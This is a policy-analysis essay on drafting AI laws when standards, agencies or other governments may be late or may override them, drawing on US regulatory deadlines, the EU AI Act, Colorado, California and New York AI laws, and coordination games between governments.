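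### Which version of a standard?

A rule can refer to a particular edition of a standard or to whichever edition is current. A fixed reference is predictable but can become outdated. US federal regulations can generally incorporate only a specific edition of an outside document, so an agency has to amend its rule to adopt a newer one. The federal workplace rule on forklift trucks still cited a 1969 design standard in 2022, when the agency proposed updating the reference.

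An updating reference avoids that delay by giving another body control over the content. Texas's 2025 AI law gives a defence to some companies that discover their own violations, if they substantially comply with "the most recent version" of a risk management profile from NIST, the US standards agency. In July 2025, a month after the law was signed, the White House called for changes to the broader framework that the profile belongs to. If NIST revises the profile too, the conditions for the Texas defence will change without a vote by the state's legislature.

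The EU mostly uses fixed references. The Official Journal cites a particular edition of a harmonised standard, and a revised edition brings a presumption of conformity only after the Journal cites it. Similarly, an update to the code does not bind existing signatories until they sign it. This protects companies from surprises, but after the first revision some developers could be following the 2025 text and others the new one.

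The choice should depend on how fast the subject changes and how much the drafter trusts the body that revises the standard. A fixed edition is fine for the CV company's quality management system, because good record-keeping changes slowly. Methods for testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack may be outdated within months. For these, a drafter could have new editions take effect automatically after 90 days unless the regulator objects, and let companies use the old edition for another six months. The regulator would keep control of the content, and an old test would no longer stay in force because the regulator missed a deadline.

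## Making the awaited body deliver

Interim rules reduce the harm from a late decision, but a drafter can also try to get the responsible body to decide sooner. The main tools are a deadline, a default rule that takes effect if the body is late, a rival body that can do the job instead, and extra resources or simpler procedures.

### Deadlines that agencies usually miss

The best evidence on deadlines comes from the United States, where Congress often orders an agency to write a regulation by a set date. *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) compared federal rules with and without statutory deadlines. About 8% of the rules had one. Agencies met only 27% of these deadlines between 1988 and 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*. But rules with a deadline took about 100 days less than comparable rules without one. The average rule took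 511 days, so even a deadline that the agency will probably miss may shorten the work by about a fifth.

The true effect of deadlines could be larger or smaller than the measured difference, because Congress tends to set them for the more important rules. Those rules may be harder to write but may also get more staff.

*Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines* (Atherley 2015), a study for the think tank R Street, provides more recent data. It covers more than 4,320 statutory deadlines from 1995 to 2014, of which nearly 2,700 had enough information to judge. Agencies met about half. That doesn't necessarily mean they had improved since the earlier study, because Atherley counted temporary rules as finished ones and gave agencies the benefit of the doubt when a date was vague. GAO, Congress's audit office, has also checked the deadlines in individual laws.

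| Deadlines | Share met |
|---|---|
| Statutory, 1988–2003 (Gersen and O'Connell) | 27% |
| Statutory, 1995–2014 (Atherley) | 46–51% |
| Set by a court (Atherley) | Nearly 80% |
| Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 (GAO) | 24% |
| Superfund amendments on toxic sites, to March 1989 (GAO) | About half, including some likely to be met |

Agencies meet court deadlines more often than statutory ones, partly because somebody can enforce them. When an agency ignores a date in a statute, Congress usually can't sue, and its main remedy is to pass another law. Easier dates may also explain some of the difference, since a judge can hear how long the work will take before setting one. The EU can't use court deadlines for its AI standards because CEN and CENELEC are private associations, and the AI Act gives nobody a right to sue them over a late standard.

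A deadline without enforcement can slip by many years. *Compelling Compliance* (Sylvester, 2024) gives the example of the REAL ID Act of 2005, which required federal agencies to refuse identity cards that did not meet new standards. The first compliance date was in 2008, and the government eventually moved enforcement to May 2025.

Deadlines can also lower the quality of the work. Gersen and O'Connell found that agencies facing a deadline were more likely to issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. *Deadlines and Comprehensive Regulations*, a student journal article by Porat, reviews other studies with similar results. In those studies, the US drug regulator with a deadline approved more drugs that it should have rejected, and the Environmental Protection Agency wrote better analyses of its rules when it had more time.

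Lavertu and Yackee found in *Regulatory Delay and Rulemaking Deadlines* that agencies were more likely to finish a proposed rule if it had a statutory deadline, but that the agencies' own target dates for those rules were less accurate. The same may be true of the awaited body, so a drafter who imposes a deadline should put less trust in the dates that the body announces in reply.

### The hazardous waste bans

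In 1976 Congress gave the EPA 18 months to write rules on hazardous waste. The agency missed the deadline and issued the main rules between 1980 and 1982, under a court order. In *State of Ill. v. Gorsuch* (1981), the federal district court in Washington refused the EPA's request for another two years, made "on the most shallow showing". *An Overview of RCRA* (Hill, 1991), a guide to the waste law by an EPA lawyer writing in a personal capacity, attributes the delay to a lack of funding under President Carter and then to the Reagan administration's plans to deregulate industry.

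Congress responded with the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984. GAO counted 76 deadlines in the amendments, 8 of them with default rules, which American lawyers call "hammers".

The best-known default was in a law that banned landfilling and other land disposal for one group of wastes after another, on five dates between November 1986 and May 1990. A company could escape the ban by treating its waste to a standard set by the EPA. If the EPA had not set the standard by the date, the ban would cover even well-treated waste, because there would be no standard to meet. Factories across the country could have been left with no legal place to put their waste.

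The law let the EPA postpone a ban for up to two years if the country had too few treatment plants, but not because a regulation was late.

Hill records that the EPA issued all of these treatment standards on time. The EPA (1990) announced the last of the five rules on 8 May 1990, the day it was due. The agency did much worse on deadlines in the same law that had no default:

| What the EPA had to write | Default if late | Result |
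|---|---|---|
| Treatment standards for existing wastes, in five groups | Ban on land disposal | Five rules, the last on its due date |
| Treatment standards for wastes it listed later, within six months of listing | None | Missed, followed by a lawsuit and an agreed timetable |
| Standards for underground tanks that nobody can enter to inspect, by 1 March 1985 | None | Missed, followed by a lawsuit |

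The second row comes from the EPA's *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program*, and the third from *Environmental Defense Fund v. Thomas* (1986). The first two rows are the most useful to compare because both involve the same agency doing the same kind of work under the same law.

Hill's account is slightly too favourable. The rules of 1988 and 1989 left out some of the wastes scheduled for those years. Until May 1990, the law set only a mild default for these wastes, which let companies keep using a landfill if it met stricter design rules and they certified that they had no practical alternative. The EPA dealt with these wastes in its last rule, just before the full ban would have applied to them. The severity of the default therefore seems to have mattered, as well as its existence.

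Meeting the dates also left the EPA with more work later. A waste company challenged part of the 1990 rule, and a court ruled that the EPA had to deal with other hazardous substances the waste might contain. The EPA issued four more sets of rules between 1991 and 1998 to comply with the ruling and to catch up on the standards it had missed.

The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 used a gentler default for food labels. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not finish its rules within 24 months, its proposed rules would become final. The FDA largely met the deadline, though it habitually missed others. But a case study that the Congressional Research Service cites found that the agency neglected other duties, passed decisions down to junior staff and arguably had too little time for some of the science.

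### Who has to dislike the default

The land disposal ban would have fallen on industry rather than directly on the EPA. Without it, companies might have welcomed a delay. J. Winston Porter, the EPA official in charge of waste, explained in EPA Journal's *The Challenge of Hazardous Waste* (1986) that the defaults were "typically more draconian than the Agency's normal requirements" to give companies a reason to help the agency finish.

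The same reasoning applies to the company that sells CV-screening software. Suppose complying with a finished accuracy standard would cost it €20,000 a month. If no duty applies until the standard is ready, each month of delay saves the company €20,000, and an expert it sends to the standards committee has little reason to hurry. If a default test costing €50,000 a month applies in the meantime, each month of delay costs the company an extra €30,000. A default test costing €5,000 a month would be too mild, because the company would still save €15,000 for each month of delay.

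The company also has to believe that the default will take effect. If it thinks legislators will cancel the default with probability *r*, it expects delay to cost €50,000 × (1 − *r*) a month. When *r* is above 60%, this is less than the €20,000 cost of the finished standard, so the company gains from delay again. A default test costing €100,000 would raise that threshold to 80%, but it would also put legislators under more pressure to cancel the default.

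The AI Act's original start date had a similar weakness. In August 2026, companies would have had to meet the high-risk duties without standards, and most wanted to avoid that. But asking the legislators to move the date was easier than getting a committee to agree on how to measure accuracy, and the legislators moved it.

Usually somebody will prefer the default. An environmental group that opposed all landfill might have been happy for the EPA to miss its dates. A drafter should find out who would gain from the default and whether they can slow the work, for example by suing or objecting in committee.

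Defaults also help only with delays that effort can shorten. The EPA could write rules faster by giving them priority. But if a committee is late because nobody knows how to test for something, a harsh default will mostly lead it to issue a weak standard on time.

### Common specifications as a rival

A legislature that cannot punish a standards body can let someone else do its job. Under the AI Act, the European Commission may write common specifications, which bring the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. The member states vote on them in a committee. Article 41 allows this only if the Commission has requested a standard and at least one of the following is true:

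- no standards body accepted the request
- the standards bodies missed the deadline
- the standard does not deal well enough with fundamental rights
- the standard does not comply with the request

The Commission must also have cited no harmonised standard on the subject, and there must be no prospect of it citing one "within a reasonable period". For accuracy, data and bias, the standards bodies have missed their deadlines and the Commission has cited nothing, so only the last condition can be disputed. The standards bodies can influence that condition, because each new date they promise makes a citation look closer. A drafter could prevent this by replacing "a reasonable period" with a fixed number of months after the missed deadline.

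By early December 2026 there was no sign that the Commission had adopted any common specifications under the Act.

CEN and CENELEC accept common specifications only as a last resort. They object that the Commission can write them without the consensus of industry, consumer groups and national standards bodies, and that the specifications may diverge from international standards. They also have a self-interested reason to object, since their national members sell standards and would lose work to the Commission. But the objection has some merit under the AI Act, because a company that does not follow common specifications must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. A poor specification would therefore be harder to ignore than a poor standard.

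The Commission might not be faster either. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation also covers some products with no medical purpose, such as coloured contact lenses and skin fillers, but only once the Commission has adopted common specifications for them. The deadline, postponed because of the pandemic, was 26 May 2021. According to the Official Journal, the Commission adopted the specifications on 1 December 2022, 18 months late. They applied from June 2023, and the regulation did not cover these products until then.

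A rival supplier can push the first body to deliver without producing anything itself, as long as the first body believes it could. To make that believable, the Commission would need a draft. It could start from the text that the standards committee has already put out for public comment, much as the US food labelling law used the FDA's own proposal. The standards bodies own the copyright in their drafts, so the Commission should settle the right to reuse them when it requests a standard.

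### More help and fewer steps

Some bodies are late because they lack staff or money. Hill attributes the EPA's first missed deadlines to low funding. *Setting the Regulatory Agenda* (Bertelli and Doherty, 2019) found that both capacity and politics affect how an agency responds to a statutory deadline. The Congressional Research Service warns that a default rule without extra resources can pull staff away from an agency's other work.

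The AI standards committee already had more than 1,000 experts, so adding more might only have produced more comments to answer. Paid editors and extra Commission staff to check the drafts could help more. The risk management draft waited five months between leaving its working group and entering public enquiry, partly because of that check.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC approved exceptional measures to have the AI standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. A draft that passes its public enquiry can be published without the formal vote. For the six most delayed drafts, a small group of experts already taking part would finish the text before the working groups saw it again.

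Both measures save time by reducing the number of people who can change the text. Skipping the formal vote removes national standards bodies' last chance to reject a draft that has changed since the enquiry. A small drafting group gives each member more influence, which may disadvantage trade unions, consumer groups and small firms that can spare few experts. These groups are also the most likely to raise a hiring tool's effects on rejected applicants.

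The measures have had little visible result so far. The only finished standard, on quality management, still needed a formal vote because its draft failed the enquiry. Four drafts had reached public comment by the end of July 2026. The small drafting group may have helped some of them, but they might have reached that stage without it. CEN already plans to publish two of the four after the target date.

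Skipping the formal vote could not have saved much time, because a vote normally lasts about two months and most of the 41-month wait for the first standard came before its enquiry. A drafter looking for steps to remove should start with the stage that takes the most time.

### Hiring auditors before writing the standards

A current US case raises the question of which of two late pieces should come first. In September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments named after the Trump administration's term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord had no dates until December, when the White House published these, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

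| Date | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

The published commitments don't make the audits depend on the standards. The auditors are to "monitor model safety", and the standards are the companies' own, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. A company can therefore hire an auditor in December without waiting for anyone.

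In practice, part of the audit has to wait. The controls are meant partly to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, and an auditor can test in early January whether a model does this. But to judge whether the company's controls are good enough, the auditor needs something to compare them with, which the company may not have written until the end of the month.

An auditor hired before the standards are written can arrange access to models and records, and can warn the company if a proposed standard is too vague to check. But an auditor who helps write the standards will later review their own work. The company may also learn what the auditor plans to test, then write standards it already meets. Since each company sets its own minimum, a clean audit at one may mean less than a critical audit at another.

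The NTIA, a US agency for telecommunications policy, has considered AI audits that begin before technical standards are finished. It recommends that auditors disclose their methods and how they judge their own independence, so that others can evaluate them. For the accord, this would mean publishing each audit's criteria along with its result.

The later dates are also close together. A board committee that meets on 31 January could confirm that the standards exist, but could hardly tell whether the company follows them. The government's AI task force has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). Counted from late September or early October, the 120 days also end around late January, so the companies will probably have to write their standards without the report.

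The companies will probably meet the December date, because hiring an auditor is largely within their control. Stan notes that the audits themselves have no finishing date. Each company could add one to the auditor's contract, such as 90 days after the standards are due. The contract could also require the auditor to judge the company's controls against a published outside framework if the company has no standards by 31 January. To give the company a reason to finish on time, that framework would have to be stricter than the standards the company would write for itself.

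## Legislating while another government may override or undercut the rule

The White House Accord relies on promises by six companies, and US states have continued to write their own AI laws, knowing that Congress could override them. No other government can repeal the rules of a country such as the UK, but if a larger market chooses laxer ones, companies may launch there first or threaten to leave the UK.

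In both cases the drafter has to decide whether a rule that may not last is still worth passing. Suppose a state rule on hiring tools costs companies $6 million to set up and then prevents $10 million of harm a year, after running costs. If Congress displaces it after two years, the rule has prevented $20 million of harm, for a net benefit of $14 million. It breaks even after 7.2 months in force. If companies can reuse three-quarters of the set-up work under the federal law, only $1.5 million of the set-up cost is wasted, and the rule breaks even in under two months. The worst result is when companies prepare for a rule that never starts, because they pay for the preparation and nobody gets any protection.

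### Congress tries to displace state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. Senators then tried a five-year compromise, but Marsha Blackburn, a Republican cosponsor, turned against it because Congress had not yet passed its own protections for children and creators. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, according to the Center for American Progress (2025), which opposes preemption. A second attempt faded that December. Whitford (2025), in *Second withering of US state AI law preemption push shows losing strategy*, concluded that supporters might have to do the harder work of writing a federal framework.

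On 20 March 2026, the White House published a framework and asked Congress to turn it into law by the end of the year, according to the law firm Proskauer. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV OnPoint* (2026) immediately warned that a lack of consensus could doom it. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have displaced state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about advanced AI.

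The part on the most advanced models became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The bill would set national standards for transparency, independent audits and incident reporting, which are also the main subjects of the state laws it would displace.

| Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | No enforcement for ten years, later cut to five | Removed by the Senate, 99–1 |
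| Second attempt, late 2025 | A renewed push for preemption | Faded in early December |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Asks Congress to displace them | A request to Congress, with a year-end target |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Displaced for three years | Draft; one part became the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Displaces laws on frontier models | Introduced in the House |

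By 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that have not passed will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith 2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible. Such a law would normally need President Trump's signature as well as Democratic votes. A state drafter therefore can't count on federal preemption in 2027 or rule it out.

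### What the president can do without Congress

In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order meant to create a "minimally burdensome" national AI policy. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, argues that no president or agency can erase a state AI law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right about an executive order on its own, but its claim about agencies is slightly too broad, because a federal regulation can displace state law if Congress has authorized the agency to write it.

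The administration has other ways to pressure states. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* describes orders to agencies to challenge state laws, threats to withhold federal money, and direct appeals to Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah.

Lawsuits have had the most visible effect. On 9 April 2026, xAI sued to block Colorado's AI Act. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) reports that the Justice Department joined the case against the state about two weeks later, and that Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. A federal court blocked enforcement three days later.

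Jung counts this as the first win for the department's AI Litigation Task Force, but it was a limited one. The court issued a temporary restraining order, which keeps things as they are while the case continues and does not settle whether the law is valid. The state had already stopped enforcing the law. Still, for a company deciding that spring whether to spend money on compliance, the order was reason enough to wait.

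### The bill Anthropic circulated

In June 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress.

The draft would displace state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for advanced models, but not child-safety or civil-rights laws. The federal government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. To do so, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reports (Stanciuc, 2026).

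Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, finds that the preemption in Anthropic's draft bill is mostly similar to the FRONTIER Act's. Both bills would displace California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. But Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The draft sets no standards for the evaluators who check models and would not let the Commerce Department set any later.

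That combination should worry a drafter more than the preemption alone. If the states can't act and the federal agency can't update the rules, only Congress can, and it has so far struggled to pass any AI framework. Requiring a court's approval can be justified because it protects a company from an administration that wants to punish it. But a law could keep that protection without freezing the standards, by letting an agency update them while a judge decides whether to block a particular model.

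Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and would change. In December the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that some congressional offices had asked for legislative text, that the team had gone beyond its task and that he had not read the document (EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*). The June position is still a useful test for any federal bill. A state can reasonably accept a federal law that overrides its own if the federal law protects its residents at least as well, but it needs to see that law first.

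### Colorado's three start dates

Colorado passed one of the first broad state AI laws, SB 24-205, in May 2024. It would have required developers and users of high-risk systems, including hiring tools, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, but those duties never took effect.

| Date | What happened | Start date afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Governor Jared Polis signed the law | 1 February 2026 |
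| August 2025 | Legislators postponed it in a special session | 30 June 2026 |
| 27 April 2026 | A federal court blocked enforcement | 30 June 2026, but unenforceable |
| 14 May 2026 | Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027 |

Polis had signed the first law with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. By the special session of August 2025 they still couldn't agree on how to improve it, so they changed only its effective date. The 2026 replacement followed industry criticism and the lawsuit. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments.

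Many requirements remain under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*. An employer must tell applicants before using the CV company's tool. If the tool materially influences a rejection, the employer has 30 days to explain its role in plain language. The applicant can correct wrong personal data and request human review where that is commercially reasonable. The CV company must give employers instructions and describe the tool's known limits.

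The new law's content also depends on rules about these notices and reviews, which the attorney general must write by 1 January 2027. The duties begin on that date even if the rules are late. Davis Polk describes the start as conditional on the rules, but the signed text contains no such condition. The legislature gave the department $46,190 for the work, assuming it needed two-fifths of a full-time employee.

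The legislators sensibly brought some rule-writing powers into force at once and delayed the duties until January. But their list of early powers seems to contain a mistake. It cites a subsection on joining parties to lawsuits instead of the one before it, which contains the general power to write rules. That general power covers the meaning of "materially influence", the most disputed term in the law, so an opponent could argue that any early rule on the term is invalid.

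The Colorado attorney general's department published draft rules on 11 August and promised a revision by 23 September (*Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*). The revision is dated 6 October, 87 days before the duties start. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months after the final rules. The attorney general, Phil Weiser, kept the start date but said he would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the Chamber, Crenshaw objects that such a statement does not bind future enforcement (*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, 2026).

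The objection is strong here. Weiser can't serve a third consecutive term, so a successor will take over in January, days after the duties begin. The law itself gives companies some protection, generally allowing them 60 days to correct a violation if the attorney general thinks it can be corrected. This protection doesn't cover knowing or repeated violations, and it expires in 2030.

The January date still stood on 20 November, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). If that date holds, Colorado will have postponed its protections by 11 months and narrowed them. Companies that prepared impact assessments for the first law did work that the second doesn't require. Starting on time might not have gone better, though, since xAI could have sued in January instead of April. In July 2026, two months after Colorado repealed the first law, the Trump administration was still citing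 it in a proposal against state AI laws, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026).

### California and New York go ahead

California moved faster with a narrower law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety information and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns (Center Forward, 2026).

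New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote it, said that state lawmakers had worked together to make their laws fairly uniform. He also rejected the usual framing of the preemption debate, saying, "The question is, is Congress solving the problem or not?" (Tech Brew, *Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws*, 2025).

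SB 53 prepares for a federal rule with an *equivalence clause*, which lets a company meet a state duty by following another government's rule. It works in five steps:

1. California's Office of Emergency Services designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Its requirements for reporting serious incidents must be at least as strict as California's, although the reports need not go to California.
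2. A developer tells the office that it will comply through the federal document.
3. While the developer meets the federal requirements, it counts as complying with California's reporting duty.
4. If it breaches the federal requirements, it breaches California's law too, and the state can penalise it.
5. If the federal document no longer meets the conditions, the office withdraws the designation and the state duty applies again.

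The fourth step is the most useful to copy. The state gives up its own wording but keeps the power to enforce, so Californians are still protected if a federal agency stops enforcing its rule. Guidance also counts, so a developer that chooses to comply through a federal guidance document could face a penalty in California for not following it, even if the document isn't binding under federal law. The clause covers only incident reports, so the duty to publish a safety framework remains unless Congress overrides it.

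Colorado's replacement law uses several weaker and stronger versions of the same idea:

| Who | What the state accepts | What the company saves |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders | A federal credit notice, if it also meets the state's requirements | A second document, but not the extra content |
| Schools and universities | Notices and reviews through the channels set up under federal student-privacy law | A separate process |
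| Makers of medical devices under federal oversight | Federal oversight in place of these duties | All of the work |

The first is hardly deference, since the lender must still tell the applicant everything Colorado requires. The last poses the most risk to the public, because the exemption applies whether or not federal oversight covers the same problem. EPIC complains that the law exempts many of the industries most likely to make automated decisions (EPIC).

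### Britain waits for a larger neighbour

In July 2024 the new Labour government announced it would place requirements on the developers of the most powerful AI models. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a law the following year would make the developers' voluntary testing agreements binding.

The bill did not appear on that schedule. Officially, ministers were still refining their proposals and would consult the public. In February 2025, sources inside the governing party told British newspapers that ministers also wanted to stay in line with the new Trump administration and feared making the country less attractive to AI companies. In June 2025, Kyle moved the bill to the next session of parliament and widened it to cover copyright, which the government was then fighting over with musicians, writers and film-makers. Ministers didn't expect that session to open until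 2026, about two years after the first announcement.

In the meantime, the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, kept testing advanced models with the companies' consent, and existing regulators kept applying general law to AI in their own fields. Ministers also used a separate policing bill to propose an offence covering AI tools made to produce images of child sexual abuse. These measures could go ahead because none depended on the US government settling its policy first.

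The UK had reason to be careful, because it is a small market next to the US or the EU and a developer could lose little by delaying a release there. But ministers were waiting for a US position that nobody had promised to settle by any date. The original plan also depended less on that position than the delay suggests. The largest developers had already agreed to the testing, so turning the agreements into law would have required little more of them. Adding copyright then tied this modest measure to a much harder dispute. Similarly, reopening the EU's AI Act to change a date brought in other subjects.

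### Do early state laws lead to federal ones?

Supporters of state action say it gives Congress something to copy and a reason to act. Opponents say it splits a national market, and that companies will have wasted their work if Congress steps in. Older cases give each side some support.

| Subject | Early state law | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| Car emissions | California, 1960 | Authorised national standards in 1965; displaced state standards in 1967, with an exception for California |
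| Spam email | California, 2003 | Passed a weaker law within three months and displaced most of California's before it started |
| Labels on genetically modified food | Vermont, 2014 | Displaced state labelling laws in July 2016 |
| Notices after data breaches | California, 2002 | No general law, though every state had one by 2018 |
| Consumer privacy | California, 2018 | Considered major bills in 2022 and 2024 and passed neither |

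Congress acted in three of the five cases, and in all three, companies sold one product nationally and some wanted a single rule. The legal scholars Elliott, Ackerman and Millian argued in 1985 that carmakers opposed federal emission limits until they faced the prospect of different limits in different states, then came to prefer one federal standard. This supports the claim that state laws create pressure for federal ones. But five well-known cases are not a fair sample, and growing public concern about smog could have produced both the state and the federal laws.

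Pressure from business isn't enough to get a federal law passed either. Companies have wanted a single national privacy law for years, but the bills failed, partly because legislators disagreed over whether a federal law should replace stronger state ones and whether people should be able to sue. The argument over AI has followed a similar course.

When Congress does act, the state that went first may not like the result. California's spam law would have required companies to get a recipient's consent before sending advertising, but the federal law let them write to anyone who had not opted out. Congress displaced Vermont's labels four weeks after they became compulsory, and the national labels did not become compulsory until January 2022, which left shoppers without compulsory labels for more than five years.

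Even a negotiated exception can end. Congress let California set stricter car standards with federal permission, and later let other states copy them. In 2025 Congress cancelled three of those permissions, and California sued.

There is stronger evidence that states have influenced the content of federal AI proposals than that they have hastened a federal law. Stanciuc notes that the damage and casualty thresholds in Anthropic's draft mirror California's, and the FRONTIER Act covers much the same ground as SB 53. Congress has used the states' ideas but has not yet passed a law.

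Whether the patchwork is costly depends on the duty. A developer can publish one safety document and use it in California, New York and Illinois. But if each state prescribed its own accuracy test, the CV company would have to run three. It will face a smaller version of this problem on 1 January 2027, when California's privacy rules on automated decisions and Colorado's law both start, with very different thresholds for who must comply.

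### Choosing clauses for a law that may not last

An equivalence clause suits a duty that another government is likely to impose in similar form, such as incident reporting. It saves companies from doing the work twice and gives them less reason to lobby for preemption. It can't protect a state law that Congress expressly displaces. The clause should say who decides whether the other rule is equivalent, and should restore the state duty if that rule weakens. A country can use the same clause for a larger neighbour's law. The UK, for instance, could accept a report written for the EU while keeping its own power to act on it.

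Severable sections are useful when a law covers several subjects and some are more likely to be overridden than others. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both displace state rules on advanced models but spare child-safety laws. A state that wants to legislate on both subjects should put them in separate sections, each with its own definitions, penalties and enforcement powers. A clause saying that the rest of the law survives is not enough if the remaining sections depend on a report that companies no longer have to write.

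If Congress displaces state laws for a fixed period, as the Great American AI Act proposed, state drafters also have to plan for when that period ends. A state law could provide that the duties it imposes resume six months after the federal ban expires, so that companies have time to prepare and legislators don't need to vote again.

Delaying a rule's effective date suits a state that expects a decision soon and on a known day, but works badly when the threat is vague. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Congress will displace the hiring rule at the end of its first year. Waiting that year would allow $10 million of harm that the rule would have prevented, and would save an average of only $1.2 million, which is 20% of the $6 million set-up cost. A short delay to let companies prepare is easier to justify. California gave developers three months, which was reasonable for duties that were mainly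 publishing and reporting. If a state must postpone a rule, it should do so before companies have paid to prepare.

Matching other states' rules works well for duties that a company carries out once for the whole country. New York dropped some of its original text to match California, and developers can now use most of the same documents in both states. Some differences remain. California generally allows 15 days to report a serious incident and New York allows 72 hours, so a developer with one procedure for both will follow New York's deadline.

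States should be wary of making a law's start depend on other states passing similar ones. In 2013 Connecticut passed a food-labelling law that would take effect only after four other states, including a neighbour, had passed similar laws and the north-eastern states among them had a combined population of more than 20 million. These conditions protected local firms from being singled out, but the law set no date for taking effect if they were never met. They were still unmet when Congress overrode the law three years later. Vermont's law had a fixed start date, and it was the one companies were preparing for when Congress acted.

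## Getting several parties to move together

Connecticut's condition on its food-labelling law addressed the risk that a state acting alone would lose business to its neighbours. Governments that want to restrain the most advanced AI models face a larger version of this risk, and an obvious offer is "we will if you will". Whether that offer helps depends on what each government would do once it knew the other was going to act.

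### Two games with one payoff changed

The tables below reuse the illustrative payoffs from the earlier example of two governments, here called A and B, that can each adopt a strict rule. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to A, and the second is its value to B.

In an assurance game, each government prefers to match the other:

| | B adopts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
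| **A holds back** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, holding back while the other acts is worth 4 instead of 2:

| | B adopts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A holds back** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does better by holding back whatever B does, and so does B. They get 1 each, although both would prefer 3.

Suppose A promises to adopt the rule if B does. In the assurance game, B can believe the promise, because A gains by keeping it once B has acted. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would gain by breaking it, so B can believe it only if something forces A to keep it, such as a court or the fear of retaliation.

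Retaliation can be enough to sustain cooperation if the governments face the same choice every year. Suppose each stops cooperating for good once it catches the other cheating. A government that cheats gains 1 in the year before it is caught and loses 2 in every later year. Cooperation then holds if the chance of the contest continuing for another year is at least one third. If cheating takes two years to detect, that chance has to be at least 58%. Slow inspection therefore makes a deal much harder to sustain, and so does a belief that whoever builds the most powerful AI first will win permanently.

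### Thresholds, contracts and matching

Treaty drafters can reduce each country's risk of acting alone by setting an *entry-into-force threshold*, the number of ratifications a treaty needs before it binds anyone. An *assurance contract* applies the same idea to any promise. Parties sign one at a time, but it binds nobody until enough have signed. Crowdfunding sites use this method when they charge backers only if a project reaches its target. With a *matching pledge*, a party contributes more when others do. For example, a government might spend €1 on testing AI models for every €1 its neighbour spends.

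The first two tools remove the worst outcome in the tables, where one government acts and the other does not. They do less to reduce the temptation to stay out while others act, and how much they reduce it depends on the number chosen.

Suppose ten governments could each adopt a rule that gives every one of them a benefit of 1 but imposes a loss of 4 on the adopter. If all ten adopt it, each gains 10 − 4, or 6. If a treaty takes effect only when all ten join, any government that refuses ends the deal and gets 0 instead of 6. If the treaty needs only five members, it may stop at five, with members gaining 1 each and outsiders gaining 5 each. Members would stay because leaving would end the treaty, but outsiders wouldn't join because they would then gain only 2.

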